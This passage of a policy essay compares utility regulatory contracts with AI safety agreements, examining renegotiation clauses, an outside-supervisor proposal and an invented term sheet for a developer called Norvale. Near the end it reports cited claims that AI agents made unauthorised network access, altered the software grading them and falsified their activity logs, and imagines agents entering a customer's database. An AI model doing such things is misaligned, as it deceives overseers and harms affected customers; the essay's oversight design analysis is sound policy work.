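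Weak oversight is likely to matter at least as much in AI as in water. A water regulator can estimate what an efficient company would pay for a pipe, but when an AI developer says a test would take three months and expose trade secrets, an official may have no way to check. The US testing centre has a small budget and has repeatedly lost its director. A government that signed a detailed agreement before building the expert body would repeat a mistake that many Latin American governments made.

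Early shocks are even more likely in AI than in utilities. Currency crises hit Latin America a few times in a decade, but a new AI capability or a serious incident can make an agreement outdated within months. Requests to renegotiate may also come from both sides. In utilities, a shock usually raised the company's costs, so the company asked for relief. In AI, a dangerous new capability would lead the government to ask for stricter duties, while a rival's advance would lead the developer to ask for looser ones, and both could happen at about the same time.

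When public services rely on one developer's model, the government depends on that developer much as it does on a utility. If the developer ran short of money, it could ask to skip tests to release a product sooner, much as Thames Water's creditors want relief from penalties. The government would then be in a worse position than Britain is with Thames, unless it had a legal way to keep the model running and the developer's safety staff at work under new management. It would also need to consider whether a failing developer's most dangerous models should keep running.

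### Findings that may not

The high renegotiation rates in water come from local monopolies. A city cannot easily switch to another water network, whereas an office can often switch AI models. Guasch attributes the low rates in telecommunications and energy partly to competition of this kind. But competition helps a government more when it is buying AI models than when it is overseeing them. If a developer refuses to let testers examine its new model, they cannot learn whether that model is dangerous by examining a rival's.

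Fixed assets also matter less for AI developers than for utilities. A mayor can refuse a water company's agreed price increases knowing that the company cannot dig up its pipes and leave. A developer can more easily use its models and data centres to serve other customers, so a government gains less by waiting until the developer has invested and then changing the terms. The government's power to block sales still gives it leverage, as the restrictions on unreleased models in summer 2026 showed, but it has that leverage with each new model, whether or not the developer has made one large early investment.

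AI safety agreements would differ most from utility agreements in what the parties argue about. Most utility renegotiations concerned the prices customers pay and the investment those prices support. An agreement on AI safety would normally set no prices, so officials could not use it to cut bills before an election, and developers could not claim that a tariff is too low. This would remove two common causes of renegotiation, but also the usual way of settling one. When a water regulator adds a duty, it can let the company charge more to pay for it. Without that option, an AI developer that faces a costly new test is likely to ask for relief from another safety duty instead.

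## Clauses for orderly change, and a worked agreement

A developer that wants relief from a safety duty will probably ask for it whether or not its contract mentions such requests. The contract can set who hears the request, how long the decision takes and which terms apply in the meantime. *The relationship between regulation and contracts in infrastructure industries* (Stern, 2012) treats handling such requests as a large part of a regulator's job and describes regulation as "ordered renegotiation". Stern includes planned reviews, which the Latin American studies left out of their counts of renegotiations.

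### Why a regulator allows a simpler contract

Stern argues that a regulatory agency helps a contract last by letting the parties write it more simply, resolving misunderstandings about its meaning and giving them a procedure for changing it. Simplicity matters because contingencies multiply quickly. Suppose a contract covers five kinds of hazard, each of which can be low, medium or high. If the right response depends on the combination, the drafters have to specify responses for 3⁵, or 243, cases. If they trust an agency to choose the response, they only need to specify its aims, the limits on its powers and the procedure it must follow.

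Stern (2003) had already made a similar argument in *Regulation and Contracts for Utility Services*, based on the history of British railways and electricity. He conjectured that contracts and regulators work better together, because an agency makes contracts easier to monitor, enforce and revise.

In the nineteenth century, private companies in Britain and France often built such networks under contracts of 20 to 25 years. According to Stern (2009), in *The Regulatory and Institutional Dimension of Infrastructure Services*, neither country created regulators strong enough to sustain the arrangement through two world wars and the economic crises around them, and nationalisation followed after 1945. Private provision survived in the United States, where regulators protected both consumers and investors. This comparison supports Stern's argument, but the United States also escaped most wartime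 destruction, so its regulators may explain only part of the difference.

Good courts may also explain some of the statistical evidence, including in the Latin American studies. Stern reports that studies that allowed for this still found benefits from better regulation, but in a 2008 telecoms study, Gasmi and Recuero Virto did not reproduce the benefits they had found two years earlier.

A contract can also conflict with an agency's decisions. For example, an AI contract might count any day on which testers can log in as a day of access, while the agency later counts only days with the final model. The developer could then choose which rule to follow. Some governments reduce this problem by letting the contract limit the agency's decisions for the first five to seven years, while the agency recruits staff. Stern considers this a success in Ugandan and Romanian electricity distribution, but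 Delhi had major difficulty moving to a system with more discretion. He estimates that an agency needs at least 20 qualified professionals, and three to five years to earn investors' trust. An AI agency that took that long could still be establishing itself when a four-year agreement ended.

In *The regulatory asset base and regulatory commitment*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Stern discusses the asset value on which British regulators calculate a company's return. He argues that its most important feature is the process for reassessing and revising it. An AI agreement's list of hazard tests needs such a process even more, because tests go out of date much faster than infrastructure such as pipes.

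Good procedures cannot make up for a poorly defined duty. *Revisiting the strengths and limitations of regulatory contracts in infrastructure industries*, a review of contracts in developed and developing countries, finds that the major problems tend to arise when officials prepare the tender documents.

### The clauses compared

Orderly change depends mostly on nine kinds of clause. The table lists abuses that each clause makes possible, several of which resemble episodes in the utility cases.

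| Clause | What it does | What it prevents | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopener | Lists events that allow new terms before the agreement ends, and the procedure for agreeing them | Both sides having to keep terms that a new danger has made useless | The developer describes an ordinary setback as a listed event |
| Fixed review date | Lets both sides propose changes on a known date | Constant requests for changes | Either side withholds bad news until the review is over |
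| Expiry date | Ends the agreement unless the parties renew it | Bad terms lasting indefinitely | The side that would do better without an agreement stalls |
| Expert determination or arbitration | Gives a technical question to a specialist, or a wider dispute to arbitrators who hear both sides | Deadlock, or one side judging its own case | The developer buries the decision-maker in evidence, or proposes one who depends on the industry for work |
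| Temporary stop | Halts an activity until someone decides whether it is safe | Irreversible harm during a dispute | Officials keep renewing the stop until it amounts to a ban |
| Penalties secured by a deposit | Places the developer's money with a third party, which pays any penalty from it | Years of litigation to collect a penalty | The developer treats the deposit as the price of breaking the rules |
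| Exit and handover duties | Keep some duties in force after a party leaves, and require it to pass on records | A developer leaving to avoid a decision | The developer moves its work to a company that never signed |
| Publication | Makes the terms, changes and reasons public | Secret favours and unannounced weakening | Either side marks embarrassing material as confidential |
| Equal terms for rivals | Offers every comparable developer the same terms | Favouritism, and a penalty for signing first | Developers use one lenient deal to loosen everyone's terms |

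The parties' bargaining power depends heavily on which terms apply while they disagree. If an AI contract kept the old terms until both sides agreed, as Hong Kong's electricity contracts do, a developer with lenient terms could keep them by prolonging the negotiations. A temporary stop instead puts pressure on the developer to agree, so the contract needs time limits on both the stop and the negotiations.

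Expert determination is usually quicker than arbitration but suits only narrow questions. A specialist can rerun a test and say within days whether a model scored above its predecessor. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to release means judging how much risk the public should bear, and the developer will want a hearing on that. Neither procedure can supply money or staff that a party lacks, as the London Underground arbiter's decision on Metronet showed.

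The deposit has to be large enough to deter developers from breaking the agreement. If a developer would gain $40 million by hiding a fault and has a 50% chance of getting away with it, only a penalty above $80 million would deter it. The deposit must cover that amount if the government wants to collect without a lawsuit. The largest developers can afford this more easily, so a fixed sum could discourage smaller ones from signing.

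Equal terms could also lower standards. Suppose five developers give testers 30 days with each model and the government lets a sixth give them ten. If the other five can automatically claim the same concession, testers could lose 20 days with every model because of one weak negotiation. A better clause would require the government to publish its reason for a concession and extend the concession only to rivals to which the same reason applies.

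### A contract with an outside supervisor

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose several of these clauses for a contract between an AI laboratory and an outside supervisor. They published it in October 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. They welcome that promise, but as far as they can see, no laboratory has said who outside it can stop anything.

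Their supervisor would be a team inside the laboratory with an employee's access. A fund to which all participating laboratories contribute would pay the team, so that no laboratory could cut off the people examining it. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. This power would cover a short published list of actions:

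- starting a training run above a stated amount of computation
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, which is a closed environment for testing them

The contract would also specify what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act, because a regulator can fail by never using its strongest powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023.

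For now, they ask laboratories only to publish who holds these powers and how long each new model takes to build and check, which a laboratory can do alone. A binding stop would put the first laboratory to accept it at a disadvantage, so the stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, just as some treaties come into force only after enough ratifications.

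The signing condition addresses developers' fear of going first, but it creates other problems that depend on how many must sign. If all six leading developers must sign, any one of them can block the arrangement. If four are enough, the fourth can demand concessions for completing the group, and the other two can continue without the stops. The government would do better to settle the terms before it seeks signatures.

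The proposal is also unclear about the independent body. In the main text, it receives unresolved concerns and can extend an emergency stop. But the suggested term sheet in the appendix says it is "not a regulator" and gives it no power to stop anything. It would only publish judgments, normally every six months, on whether laboratories had properly explained who controls their decisions. A body that works this way could not rule on a stop that expires in days, so the contract would need a separate appeal panel.

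The appendix also limits each contributor to 20% of the independent body's funding. Four laboratories could therefore supply at most 80%, and the investors who are also meant to contribute would have to cover the rest. If the investors gave less, the body would have to turn down some of the money the laboratories offered.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want the contract to say what happens in each case, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. They think these measures would hold only willing laboratories, and that lasting oversight needs a law with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions, for which the contract "is not a substitute."

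The evidence for the design is limited. The paper collects fifty older checks on power, from football referees to bank capital rules, but presents them as illustrations and does not claim they would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on decision-review tools that laboratories might need if they adopted the proposal. The paper's closest precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, before a statute created a central bank, examined its members when rumours spread and could expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank depended on the other members, whereas a frontier developer can work without its rivals' approval.

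### A term sheet for an invented developer

The following illustrative term sheet uses invented numbers and an invented developer, Norvale, one of six at the frontier. The government has no AI statute, so every power comes from the contract. An independent reviewer oversees the company, and disputes go to three arbitrators whom both sides chose before signing.

| Duty | Form it takes | Who decides | Trigger for change | Time limit |
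|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access: testers get the final version, with and without safeguards | Fixed formula: 20 working days before release, plus 5 for each listed hazard test on which the model beats its predecessor | Nobody afresh; the arbitrators settle disputed scores | A dangerous ability that no listed test measures | The reviewer adds a test within 10 working days and can add up to 20 days of access |
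| Incident reporting | Fixed deadline for listed events, such as a model entering another company's systems or showing a new dangerous ability | The reviewer decides whether an event is on the list | A serious incident of an unlisted kind | First report 72 hours after the first alert; full account within 30 days |
| Security of model files and internal systems | Independent review with a public consultation every year | The reviewer sets the standard | A theft or attack that the standard did not foresee | Norvale repairs serious faults within 30 days |
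| Release decisions, including wider use inside the company | Independent review of each major model | The reviewer, with an appeal to the arbitrators | New evidence of danger, before or after release | A temporary stop lasts 14 days, and the arbitrators can extend it once by 14 |
| Audit funding | Fixed formula: 0.2% of spending on computing power, paid into a shared fund | Nobody afresh; an accountant checks the spending | The reviewer's costs exceed the fund for two years running | Payment every quarter, in advance |

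The agreement lasts four years, and either side can propose changes once a year. If Norvale spends $10 billion a year on computing power, it pays $20 million into the fund. It also deposits $150 million with a bank and, if a penalty is taken from the deposit, must replace the money within 30 days. Norvale can leave on 12 months' notice, but its duties continue during that time and pass to any company that acquires its models. The government publishes the contract, every change and the reasons.

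Any other frontier developer can sign the same terms. The reviewer gains the power to stop work once four of the six have signed, which they have. A public advocate also signs the contract and must consent before the government can release Norvale from a duty.

### A sudden jump in capability

In the second year, Norvale's staff find that an unfinished model can take control of equipment in a power station, a capability that no listed test measures. They report it within 72 hours. The reviewer stops wider use of the model inside the company for 14 days and adds a test. The finished model also beats its predecessor on two tests already on the list, so testers get 30 working days under the formula. The reviewer adds 20 more, for a total of ten weeks.

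The agreement works well in this case. If the model would earn $20 million a week, the extra four weeks cost Norvale $80 million, less than the $150 million it could lose by releasing early. Without the reopener, testers would have had only six weeks and no agreed test for the most dangerous ability.

But this depends on Norvale's staff having looked for that ability. The access clause gives testers only the final version, so if the staff had missed the ability, the model could have run inside the company for months before an outsider examined it. The reviewer should also have access during training.

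The two developers that did not sign could also release a similar model during the ten weeks. If being first is worth $500 million to Norvale, the deposit will not be enough to make it wait. The reviewer could shorten the access period, but then the least careful company would determine how long the others' models are reviewed.

### A change of government

A new minister takes office in the third year and considers the reviewer an obstacle to growth. The minister cannot cut the reviewer's budget, because the money comes from developers. Stern reports that regulators funded by a levy have been associated with better results than those funded by government revenue, which ministers can use to pressure them. The minister and Norvale also cannot quietly drop the release review, because the public advocate must consent.

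The contract is weaker if the minister attacks the institutions themselves. If a ministerial order created the advocate, another order can abolish it. If the reviewer's members have fixed terms, the minister can let them expire and leave the posts empty. The contract can reduce this danger by keeping members in place until their successors take office and by naming a substitute for the advocate, such as a consumer organisation that the government does not control.

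A minister who wants more from Norvale can do just as much damage. The government might demand that the company let the police use its model for surveillance, and threaten to exclude it from public contracts if it refuses. The arbitrators can rule that the demand falls outside the agreement, but they cannot stop the government from using its other powers, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic. Norvale might then show the reviewer less, even though the reviewer took no part in the threat.

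The legislature can also override the contract with a new law. Norvale would have no claim to compensation, because the term sheet promises none.

### A serious incident that the developer disputes

On 1 May an automatic alert records unusual traffic from Norvale's AI agents. On 2 July its engineers realise that the agents entered a customer's database, and they tell the reviewer the next day. Norvale says that a contractor set up the test incorrectly and that no harm resulted. The reviewer calls the incident a listed event.

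Such a delay is realistic. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Under the term sheet, the 72 hours ended on 4 May, so Norvale's report is 60 days late. If the contract charges $1 million a day up to $30 million, the bank pays the full $30 million from the deposit. Norvale would owe nothing if the 72 hours had started when its engineers understood the alert.

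Starting with the first alert gives the company a reason to investigate quickly, but it may also make the company report everything. Reading 2,000 alerts a week at 15 minutes each would take the reviewer 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time staff. Norvale could instead send a weekly log of all alerts and a separate report on each listed event. The arbitrators should also be able to reduce the penalty if the company found and disclosed the incident itself.

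The cause of the incident is harder to settle than the date of the report. The reviewer can stop the agents from operating outside the sandbox for 14 days, and the arbitrators can extend the restriction to 28 days while they examine the evidence. They may find it unreliable. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents altered the software that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. They recommend that a separate monitoring system record what an agent does. The contract could add that if Norvale has no such record, the arbitrators will accept the reviewer's account unless the company disproves it.

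The term sheet does not say what happens if the arbitrators have not decided after 28 days, so the stop ends and the agents can resume work. Extending the stop automatically would be safer but would reward a reviewer who delayed. A fairer solution is to let the agents resume under restrictions that the arbitrators set before the deadline, such as no access to outside networks.

### If the developer withdraws

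Now suppose the reviewer objects to releasing a model that Norvale expects to earn $1 billion. The arbitrators uphold the objection, and Norvale gives notice that it is leaving. Under the contract it must hold the model back for 12 more months, by which time rivals will probably have overtaken it. Norvale releases the model anyway and loses the $150 million deposit, but is still $850 million better off.

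The government can sue, and a court might order Norvale to keep its promise. But customers already have the model, and if Norvale has published the files, nobody can recall them. A larger deposit would help, but a developer would probably not sign if it had to set aside $1 billion for each model. The clause that binds any company acquiring the models makes it harder for Norvale to escape the agreement by restructuring, but it does not cover a separate company that Norvale's former staff set up to train a new model elsewhere.

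Norvale's cloud provider could refuse to run the unreviewed model, and its insurer could refuse to cover it, but both have commercial reasons not to. The cloud provider may earn billions from Norvale, and some cloud companies also develop AI, so a refusal could look like an attack on a competitor. The two companies would be more likely to refuse if they had made review a condition of their contracts with Norvale before the dispute began.

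Norvale's departure also affects the three developers that stay, because the power to stop work took effect only once four had signed. If the contract requires four signatures at all times, the departure frees them from that power too. If it required four only at the start, they stay bound while Norvale and the two other developers outside the contract sell whatever they like. The contract could keep the three bound for six months while the government looks for a replacement or passes a law, but they would probably not accept the disadvantage for much longer.

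A statute with default duties would give Norvale less reason to leave the contract, because those duties would apply once it left. The government could make them stricter than the contract to give developers a reason to stay. Its courts would still have little power over a model that Norvale trained and sold only abroad.
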